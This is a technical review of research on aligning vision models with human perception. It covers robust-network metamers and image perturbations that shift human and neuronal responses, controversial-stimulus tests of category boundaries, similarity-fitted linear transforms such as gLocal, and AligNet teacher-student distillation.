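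A model's robustness did not reliably predict how recognizable its metamers were. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained models scored higher than the rest on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. One had filters that reduce distortion when the network shrinks its internal images, and the other had a first stage modeled on the primary visual cortex. The metamers of the version with the filters were much easier to recognize.

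Feather and colleagues found a likely explanation by testing each model's metamers on other models. The metamers that other models failed to recognize were usually the ones that people failed to recognize. Much of what an ordinary network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this account. It generated metamers from several networks at once, switching between them every few steps, and even late-stage metamers could look natural and recognizable.

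### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes that mislead an adversarially trained model also mislead people. They used four ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and three trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1, 3 and 10 respectively. They used projected gradient descent to alter photographs of animals in nine categories so that a network would give a wrong answer, or a particular wrong answer such as "cat" for a dog. They then showed the altered images to 119 people, each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked which animal they saw.

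Changes found with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes found with the network trained at size 3 made people give up the original category about 90% of the time at size 30, the largest size in the main comparison. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect. When the method was applied to arbitrary photographs from the internet, people chose the target category 55% of the time.

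A change of size 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random changes of that size don't disrupt recognition. But it is still visible, because when spread evenly over the image's 150,528 color values, it shifts each one by about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. It is also ten times the size used to train the network, and large enough to draw some features of a cat onto a dog. The result shows that robust networks use features that people also use, whereas ordinary networks respond to changes of the same size in patterns that people disregard.

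The match was incomplete. To be misled equally often, people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did, one trained in the same way from a different random start. More robust training was not always better. The network trained at size 3 had much more effect on people than the one trained at size 1, but training at size 10 gave slightly less efficient changes.

### Steering neurons

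Similar experiments on monkeys suggest that robust networks also share features with the primate visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* tested many networks and found that, of several measures of robustness, only resistance to adversarial attacks predicted how well a network accounted for neural responses to naturalistic images. But many networks predict neural responses about equally well, so predictive accuracy is a weak way to tell them apart.

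*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers recorded from face-selective areas of a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while the animal looked at photographs. For each recording site, they fitted two linear formulas to predict the response, one from the activations of an ordinary ResNet-50 and one from those of a robust version. The two formulas were about equally accurate on new photographs. For each formula, the researchers then altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps that it predicted would lower or raise the response, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day.

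The correlation between the intended and actual responses averaged 0.86 over five sites for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The team's conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), reports that images from the robust network strengthened outlines such as the curves of a face, while those from the ordinary network mostly changed textures such as fur.

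Two networks and ten selected sites are a small sample, but later work extended the findings. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) reports that adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and the Vision Transformer consistently steered neurons as intended, based on results from five macaques and ten networks. Prince and colleagues also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks in a larger 2026 study.

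*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two formulas can predict equally well but differ so much in control. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which varies a lot between photographs, but the fitted formula gives equal weight to feature B, which hardly varies. The mistake barely affects predictions for ordinary photographs. But when the researchers alter an image to raise the predicted response, they change A and B equally, and the change in B doesn't affect the neuron. Like B, fine detail varies little between real images, and the networks that failed at control tended to add fine detail.

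### Images on which robust models disagree

All these experiments used a model to determine how to change images, then checked whether people or neurons responded to the changes as the model did. They mostly compared robust networks with ordinary ones, and did not test whether a robust network and a person divide images into the same categories. Evidence on that question was already less favorable to robust networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that in studies using Cohen's kappa, the measure of shared errors, robust models still made different errors from people.

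Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested category boundaries with controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently disagree, and at least one must therefore disagree with any given person. Tal Golan and colleagues had used such stimuli in 2020, with small images of digits and objects. When a robust model disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust model. When two robust models disagreed, the images were often unrecognizable, so people's answers were little help in locating the boundary between categories.

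To get recognizable images, Reznik and colleagues searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For each image they picked two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and gave each a different target class, $A$ and $B$. An evolutionary algorithm then proposed inputs to the generator, kept the more successful ones and varied them, for up to 500 rounds, to minimize

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

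If $f$ gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and $g$ gives "race car" 0.9, the total is 0.21. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.1, it is 2.31. The total is low only if each classifier gives its own target a high probability.

The four classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, were among the most robust available. They form six pairs, and with eight object classes there are 56 ways to assign different targets to the two classifiers in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of pair and targets, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two target labels and stating their confidence. Ten people saw each image.

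The table shows each classifier's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without attacks. It also shows how often each classifier matched individual people's choices on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
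| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

None of the agreement scores differs significantly from the 50% expected by guessing. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images weren't too ambiguous to classify.

The scores near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. On every image the two targeted classifiers choose opposite labels, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers must therefore be 50%, whatever people answer, and the four figures in the table do average 50.0%. Agreement also stayed near 50% when Reznik and colleagues looked only at images on which all ten people agreed, or only at answers that people were certain of, but the average had to be 50% in those cases too.

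The design allows one classifier to do much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. Real people did not consistently favor any of the four. In each of the six pairs, each classifier received between 42.1% and 57.9% of the answers, and no split differed significantly from even. So none of the four has boundaries close to the human ones, at least for images like these.

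A second measure accounted for how confident the person and the classifier were. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, which is weak but significantly above zero, and the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks were therefore slightly more confident when people agreed with them, but all four models agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other.

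### Models that the search did not target

Agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0% when Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images made with the other three. Much of a classifier's failure on images that target it must therefore be specific to that classifier, as Feather and colleagues found for metamers.

The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images, leaving out any closely related to the original four. The 50% limit does not apply to these classifiers, because any number of them can match people's choices on the same image. On average, they matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%, which is clearly better than guessing, but all of them fell significantly short of the human benchmark.

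The search selected images that at least one robust classifier gets wrong by human standards, so these figures don't estimate agreement on everyday photographs. The 17 other classifiers share training data, and often design features, with the original four, so they may share some of the same errors. The search didn't look for images that confuse a particular person, because nobody can run it on a human brain. This favors people in the comparison, though less so against the 17 classifiers, which the search didn't target either. Those 17 matched one another on only 67.2% of choices, so they don't simply share one nonhuman way of sorting the images.

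Among the 17 classifiers, accuracy under attack was again not significantly related to agreement with people, and neither were size and clean accuracy. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but Feather and colleagues got a similar result with 25 models and a very different test.

All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether that training brought their boundaries closer to people's. The 2020 study suggests that it did, at least for small images, but Reznik and colleagues show that a considerable gap remains.

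### Shared features without shared boundaries

The two groups of findings are compatible because a change to an image can affect a model and a person in the same way even if their category boundaries differ. If cat features are gradually added to a photograph of a dog, a robust network might switch to "cat" at a change of size 15 and a person at 30. At size 30 both label the image a cat and the experiment counts as a success, but at size 20 they disagree. This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that people needed about twice as large a change as the network. Their method changes images well past the network's boundary, while Reznik and colleagues search for images on which the boundaries differ.

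Adversarial training also affects only a small region around each training image. The classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' study learned to ignore changes of up to 4 steps per color value, which is a distance of at most about 6 in the $\ell_2$ norm that Gaziv and colleagues used. Typical photographs are 130 apart in that norm. The training objective requires the label to stay the same within the small region, but it doesn't determine where the boundaries between categories should be outside it, and the generated images could lie outside it. The classifiers can therefore be as robust as their benchmark scores suggest and still disagree with people about these images.

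The type of attack used in training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest results from networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and found that networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were significantly worse at steering people toward a chosen category. Reznik and colleagues' classifiers were all trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks might agree with people more often on controversial images, but the training objective wouldn't guarantee it.

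Reznik and colleagues suggest generative learning as a possible remedy, because it may help a model classify images far from its training examples. In the 2020 study, generative and mixed models predicted human choices better than pure classifiers did. It is not yet known whether this holds for ImageNet-sized problems. Adversarial training uses no human judgments beyond the original labels, so it adds no information about how people would sort an image that lies between two categories.

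## Can a linear transformation fitted to odd-one-out choices improve a model?

Human similarity judgments contain information that adversarial training lacks about how people group very different images. The way to use this information that takes the least compute is to freeze the network and learn a single matrix $W$ that multiplies every representation, so that each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. The matrix can strengthen, weaken or mix existing features, but it can't add information that the representation doesn't contain.

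### Early attempts

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used the simplest version, which gives each feature its own weight and doesn't mix features. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of image $i$. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. Peterson and colleagues collected ten ratings for every pair of images in each of six sets of 120 images, such as animals and furniture. They fitted the weights by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights as well as wrong predictions.

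The best network, the ImageNet classifier VGG, explained 58% of the variance in the animal ratings with unweighted features and 84% with weighted ones. For furniture, the figures were 19% and 67%. The test pairs were new, but their images could also appear in the training pairs. On images that were not in the training pairs, the weighted features explained 74% for animals and 35% for furniture.

Weights fitted to one kind of object usually failed on another. Those fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variance for animals, much less than the unweighted features did. Fitting all six sets together worked better, raising the variance explained from 30% to 60%. The weights also predicted behavior other than ratings. People learned categories of new images more easily when Peterson and colleagues formed the categories from weighted rather than unweighted similarities.

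Using one weight per feature is restrictive because a network's features are an arbitrary coordinate system. The classifier would work equally well if the features were rotated and its last layer adjusted to match. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) therefore let the matrix mix features. They used 112,784 comparisons of bird photographs, each recording which of two birds a person found more similar to a third.

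VGG's original features predicted 67.8% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method reached 78.0%, and an unrestricted matrix reached 90.3%. An earlier abstract of the same work, listed under Roads and Mozer (2020), reported 72% for the original features and 89% for the best transformation. The largest matrix had about 185 adjustable numbers per training comparison, yet it predicted held-out comparisons well. Accuracy was lower on new photographs.

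Neither study tested whether the transformed features were still useful for recognizing objects.

### Three ways to fit the matrix

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted matrices to the THINGS choices and tested the results on other tasks. They replaced each representation $x$ with $Wx + b$, where $b$ is a vector of constants, and measured the similarity of two transformed representations by their dot product. They compared three transforms, each fitted with different terms added to the penalty for wrong predictions.

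The naive transform minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \lambda \|W\|_F^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\{a_s, b_s\})$$

Here $\{a_s, b_s\}$ is the pair left after a person picked the odd one out in triplet $s$, and $p$ is its softmax probability. The first term fits $W$ to these human choices. The second is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. It keeps $W$ from overfitting the training triplets, but it also pushes the entries toward zero. If a direction in the representation separates terriers from poodles but never affects a THINGS choice, the second term shrinks it toward zero and the first term does not counteract this.

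The global transform changes the second term so that the matrix shrinks toward a scaled identity matrix instead of toward zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \lambda \min_c \|W - cI\|_F^2$$

The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $cI$ multiplies every feature by the same number and leaves all cosine similarities unchanged. The best $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, because this minimizes $\sum_k (W_{kk} - c)^2$, the only part of the penalty that depends on $c$. The penalty therefore applies only to mixing features and to scaling some more than others.

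With two features, the naive penalty is 2 if both are left unchanged and 1 if one is deleted, so it favors deletion. The global penalty is 0 if both are left unchanged and rises to 0.5 if one is deleted.

The gLocal transform adds a third term to preserve each image's neighborhood. For every ImageNet training image $i$, Muttenthaler and colleagues turned its cosine similarities $S_{ij}$ to all the other images into probabilities:

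$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, the closest images get most of the probability. If $q$ stands for the probabilities from the original representations, $r$ for those from the transformed ones and $m$ for the number of images, the local loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} q_{ij} \log r_{ij}$$

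Suppose an image has just two others to compare with, at similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. Its contribution to the sum is 0.09 if the similarities stay the same and 3.95 if they swap. The complete objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \min_c \|W - cI\|_F^2$$

where $\alpha$ balances agreement with people against preserving neighborhoods. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by how well the transform predicted human choices about objects left out of the fitting. The tasks on which they later tested usefulness played no part in the choice. In their 2024 AligNet study, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a related transform that also takes people's uncertainty into account.

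### What each transform preserves

To measure the damage to neighborhoods, the researchers found the nearest neighbor of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the representations of a large CLIP model. The naive transform kept the same nearest neighbor for 12.2% of images, the global transform for 73.7% and the gLocal transform for 76.3%. Most of the protection comes from shrinking toward the identity, and the local term adds 2.6 percentage points.

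The transforms change which objects the model represents as similar. In the original CLIP model, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between a cat and a traffic light was 0.29, smaller than the 0.31 between an otter and a warthog. The gLocal transform increased these distances to 0.98 and 0.38. The naive transform separated the cat and the traffic light further, to 1.38, but reduced the distance between the otter and the warthog to 0.006, making them almost impossible to tell apart.

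Both restrained transforms changed the broad layout of the representations much as the naive one did. Their representations resembled the naive version in the ten principal components with the most variation but were closer to the original in the remaining 758. THINGS choices mostly reflect broad groupings, so a transform can fit them by rearranging a few major directions and leaving the rest unchanged.

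### Effects on few-shot learning and anomaly detection

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five labeled images per class from six datasets. They also tested anomaly detection, in which a model sees only images of one "normal" class and must then recognize images that don't belong to it. Each test image's anomaly score was its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal images. The result is the percent chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50.

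The table shows averages for three CLIP models. The first two were trained on OpenAI's own collection of captioned images, and the third was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images.

| Model and transform | THINGS accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, original | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, naive | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8 |
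| CLIP ResNet-50, gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L, original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L, naive | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L, gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B), original | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B), naive | 60.5% | 50.7% | 93.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B), gLocal | 60.4% | 72.3% | 96.7 |

The naive transform, fitted without restraint, raised agreement with people on THINGS by 7 to 13 points but lowered few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points. The gLocal transform raised agreement by almost as much, falling less than 0.1 points short of the naive transform, and it raised few-shot accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The two transforms also performed similarly on three other sets of human similarity judgments that were not used in the fitting, where the largest gap was a rank correlation of 0.66 for gLocal against 0.69 for naive. Agreement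 on THINGS is therefore a poor guide to whether a transform has helped or harmed a model, since it barely distinguishes these two.

The naive transform did improve anomaly detection in two of the three models. A likely reason is that telling an airplane from everything else depends more on broad groupings than telling a hundred classes apart does.

Few-shot accuracy improves on average, but the change varies widely between datasets. The next table gives the change produced by the gLocal transform, in percentage points. It includes a fourth CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION images, and four classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Entity-13, Entity-30 and the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 test coarse categories. The last three columns test finer ones: the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the scenes of SUN397 and the textures of DTD.

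| Model | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | CIFAR-100 groups | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | +6.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-400M) | +3.7 | +3.1 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B) | +5.3 | +2.3 | +1.1 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| AlexNet | +4.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −7.3 | −6.5 |
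| VGG-16 | +4.7 | +1.3 | −2.1 | −6.5 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| ResNet-18 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | +9.9 | +4.0 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −2.5 |

The CLIP models gained most on the two Entity tasks, where the test subclasses are new to the classifier. In anomaly detection, the largest gain also came under a distribution shift. The score of the CLIP ViT-L trained on OpenAI's data rose from 73.7 to 87.1 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the normal training and test images belonged to different subclasses.

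The benefit is less consistent when another method already provides some of the improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues combined the transform with Tip-Adapter, a few-shot method that also uses CLIP's text representations of the class names. The two models trained on OpenAI's data improved on almost every dataset, and one of them gained nearly 19 points on CIFAR-100, but the model trained on LAION-400M got worse on all six datasets.

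The local term contributes little to these results. For the four CLIP models, average few-shot accuracy with the gLocal transform was at most 0.6 points higher than with the global one, and anomaly detection was better in two models and worse in the other two. The global transform provides most of the benefit and doesn't require processing ImageNet.

As a control, the researchers refitted the gLocal transform after replacing each human choice with one of the other two images. For the CLIP models, the refitted transform performed slightly worse than the original representations and much worse than the real transform. The gains therefore depend on the content of the choices, not just on fitting a matrix. But the control doesn't show that the information has to come from people. A list of which objects are animals, foods or vehicles might provide much of it.

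### Models trained only on ImageNet

The four ImageNet classifiers improved on Entity-13 but lost accuracy on all three fine-grained datasets, in some cases by more than 7 points. The gLocal transform improved anomaly detection for 35 of 40 combinations of CLIP model and dataset, but for only one of 36 combinations of ImageNet classifier and dataset.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classifiers don't represent the concepts by which people organize objects, so the matrix can't recover them. Their 2022 study, which fitted a similar naive transform to many networks, supports this. Networks trained on images with text or on Google's JFT-3B dataset ended up closer to people than those trained on ImageNet. The image-and-text and JFT-3B networks all reached between 60% and 61.5% on THINGS, even though the image-and-text datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. More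 data of the same kind seems to add little once a network represents the relevant concepts.

Missing concepts can explain why a transform doesn't help, but they can't fully explain why it does harm, because a sufficiently constrained transform could leave the representations unchanged. For ResNet-50, the gLocal transform averaged 89.6 on anomaly detection, while the global transform averaged 93.2, about the same as the original representations, so at least some of the loss comes from the particular fit. The researchers chose the settings that best predicted human choices, which may not be the best settings for other tasks.

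### High scores after fitting

A good THINGS score after fitting is also weak evidence that the original model organized images as people do. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted a full matrix to each of 20 varied vision models, using the same shrinkage toward a scaled identity. Several models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

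They then ran simulations in which the right answer was known. One fitted model generated odd-one-out choices in place of people, with as much inconsistency as real participants show. They refitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked whether the generating model predicted them best. It did in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with 4.2 million training triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000. The errors were systematic, with CLIP ResNet-50 often coming first on choices another model had generated.

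Using less flexible matrices made the right model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Identifying the right model hardly matters to someone who only wants a more useful representation, but it does matter for claims about which kind of training produces humanlike vision, because fitting can hide the differences between models.

### Is similarity fixed and symmetric?

All the transforms on THINGS assume that two images have a single similarity, which is the same in both directions and in any company. Attarian and colleagues tested the first part of this assumption with their bird comparisons, in which one image was the query and the other two were candidates. They defined the similarity of a query $q$ and a candidate $r$ as

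$$s_{qr} = z_q^\top W z_r$$

where $z$ is a representation. If $W$ is symmetric, swapping the two images changes nothing. Otherwise the order matters. With $z_q = (1, 0)$, $z_r = (0, 1)$ and off-diagonal entries of 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other.

The unrestricted matrix predicted people's choices better than the symmetric one, both on new images and on new combinations of familiar ones. Attarian and colleagues connect this result with older findings in psychology, such as that people may judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The unrestricted matrix also has about twice as many free entries, so some of its advantage may come from this added flexibility.

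People's mistakes in naming objects are also asymmetric. For example, they might mistake a dog for a cat slightly more often than a cat for a dog. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) found weak asymmetries in nearly all pairs of categories, but that count includes pairs with even tiny differences and rises with the number of trials, so it partly reflects chance. Confusing two categories also differs from judging how similar they are.

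In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity depends on what else is in view. They used a dataset in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers made triplets from the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, treating the rejected image as the odd one out and the query image as the context.

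Their model first applies an ordinary linear transformation to the frozen representations and scales the results to length 1. It then computes the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a transformed representation and a single-layer network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. As in the global transform, penalties keep both matrices close to the identity. In one example, the triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a cart drawn by a horse. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When the context is a deer, the model picks the canoe, as people did.

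Born and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP (an image-and-text model) and a Vision Transformer classifier, each in its original form and after AligNet training. A transform that used the context was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored it. The improvement of up to 15% given in the paper's abstract is relative. For example, accuracy for the AligNet version of DINOv2 rose from 59.8% to 68.7%.

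These gains may have a simpler cause than a change in how people compare the three images. By construction, the odd one out is always an image that the person found less similar to the query than the other two. A model that sees the query can therefore do well by picking whichever image is least like it. The method can learn this shortcut. If $A_c = cc^\top$, with $c$ now standing for the context's representation, the similarity becomes

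$$s_{ij|c} = (\tilde{x}_i^\top c)(\tilde{x}_j^\top c)$$

which is highest for the two images closest to the context. Suppose the dog, the cart and the canoe have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the deer. The dog and the cart get 0.30, and the other two pairs get 0.06 and 0.05, so the canoe is the odd one out. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the triplets may introduce regularities of this kind. None of their comparison models used the query, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

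Similarity judgments also vary from person to person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) applies a version of Peterson and colleagues' reweighting to DreamSim, a model trained on judgments of visual similarity. It keeps DreamSim frozen and fits a separate set of 1,792 feature weights for each participant, using that person's judgments of 100 images.

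## How does AligNet transfer human similarity structure to a whole network?

A linear transformation leaves the network unchanged, so it can only recombine features that the network already computes. This is a serious limit for ImageNet classifiers, which seem to lack many of the features that matter for human similarity judgments. AligNet (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, 2025; preprint 2024) instead adjusts every weight in the network.

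The 4.7 million THINGS choices cover only 1,854 images. When powerful models are fine-tuned directly on these choices, meaning that their training continues on them, they quickly overfit the small set of images and forget many of their earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff explain. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried direct fine-tuning with two models and many different settings. It led to lower agreement with people than AligNet did, even on THINGS itself, and it usually made the models worse at learning new categories from a single example.

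AligNet makes up for the shortage of images by using a teacher model in place of people. The researchers fit the teacher to the human choices with a linear transformation, use it to label millions of triplets of other images, and train the student networks on those labels.

### From single choices to probabilities

A single answer to a triplet shows what one person chose but not how close the decision was. Nearly all THINGS triplets have only one answer, so nobody can read the uncertainty off the data directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated it with VICE, a Bayesian method that Muttenthaler had published with other co-authors in 2022. VICE describes each object by a short list of numbers. For every number it learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of one fixed value. A random draw then gives one plausible version of how people represent all the objects:

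$$Y^{(r)} = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon^{(r)}$$

Here $\varepsilon^{(r)}$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\odot$ means that the multiplication goes entry by entry. Each draw gives a softmax probability for each of the three pairs in a triplet, and the researchers averaged these over 50 draws:

$$p^*(\{i,j\}) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{r=1}^{50} p(\{i,j\} \mid Y^{(r)})$$

For the earlier triplet of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, one draw might give probabilities of 0.7 for the cat and dog, 0.2 for the dog and candelabra, and 0.1 for the cat and candelabra. If another draw gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are estimates, not measured frequencies, and they depend both on how consistently people answered and on how much VICE could learn about each object.

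### Fitting the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues picked it because it had the best benchmark results of any such model at the time. They froze it and fitted a transformation $Wx + b$, as in their 2023 study, where $x$ is the model's representation of an image. Each representation has 1,152 numbers, so $W$ has about 1.3 million entries.

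The soft-alignment loss compares the estimated human probabilities $p^*$ with the teacher's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^*_s \log\frac{p^*_s}{q_s}$$

The inner sum runs over the three pairs in triplet $s$. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the human probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's similarities are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The three terms are

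$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.665} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.245} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.090} \approx -0.143 + 0.061 + 0.160 = 0.078$$

The model already favors the same pair as people, but it is too confident. Halving its similarities would reduce the divergence to less than 0.001, while doubling them would raise it to 0.51. If the loss were instead based on one person's choice of the cat and dog, doubling the similarities would lower it from 0.41 to 0.14, so training would push the model toward certainty on a triplet that people find fairly difficult.

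To keep the transformation from damaging the rest of the representation, the researchers added the penalty from the global transform, which pulls $W$ toward a scaled identity matrix:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + \lambda\|W - cI\|_F^2$$

The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. On later tasks this version worked as well as the gLocal transform.

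### Ten million synthetic triplets

The teacher can label any triplet of images, so the next step is to choose useful ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues took theirs from the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs. Had they picked at random, only about 0.3% of the triplets would have contained two images from the same class, and the students would have trained on very few triplets with closely related images.

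They therefore grouped the photographs into 500 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each image to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its images. They clustered the teacher's transformed representations, so the clusters needed no ImageNet labels and already reflected human similarity. Each triplet combines two images from one cluster with one from another.

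The researchers generated ten million triplets, since using more did not improve performance on later tasks. For each triplet, the teacher supplied a choice and the three probabilities. These labeled triplets make up the AligNet dataset. No person judged any of them, and the human data affected the labels only through the teacher's transformation.

### Training the students

The student computes its own three similarities for each triplet, and training adjusts its weights to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If $S'$ stands for the teacher's similarities, $S^\dagger$ for the student's, and $\sigma$ now for the softmax function, the loss over a batch of $B$ triplets is

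$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AligNet}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sigma(S'_s/\tau')\,\log\frac{\sigma(S'_s/\tau')}{\sigma(S^\dagger_s/\tau^\dagger)}$$

This is the same divergence as before, with the teacher in place of people. Because it compares similarities rather than the vectors themselves, a student that represents each image with 768 numbers can learn from a teacher that uses 1,152.

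The temperature $\tau'$ is 1 for the teacher, and Muttenthaler and colleagues set $\tau^\dagger$ to 100 for the student after trying several values. To reproduce probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the student's largest dot product must exceed the middle one by about 51, and the middle one must exceed the smallest by about 41. A high temperature probably suits the students because the dot product of two long vectors can be large. Without dividing by the temperature, ordinary differences between the pairs' dot products would push the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

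The complete objective also holds the weights near their starting values:

$$\min_{\theta^\dagger}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{AligNet}} + \lambda\|\theta^* - \theta^\dagger\|_2^2$$

where $\theta^*$ are the student's weights before fine-tuning and $\theta^\dagger$ are its weights during it. The second term does for the whole network what shrinking toward the identity does for a single matrix. It protects earlier learning only indirectly, because a small change in weights can still change some representations a lot.

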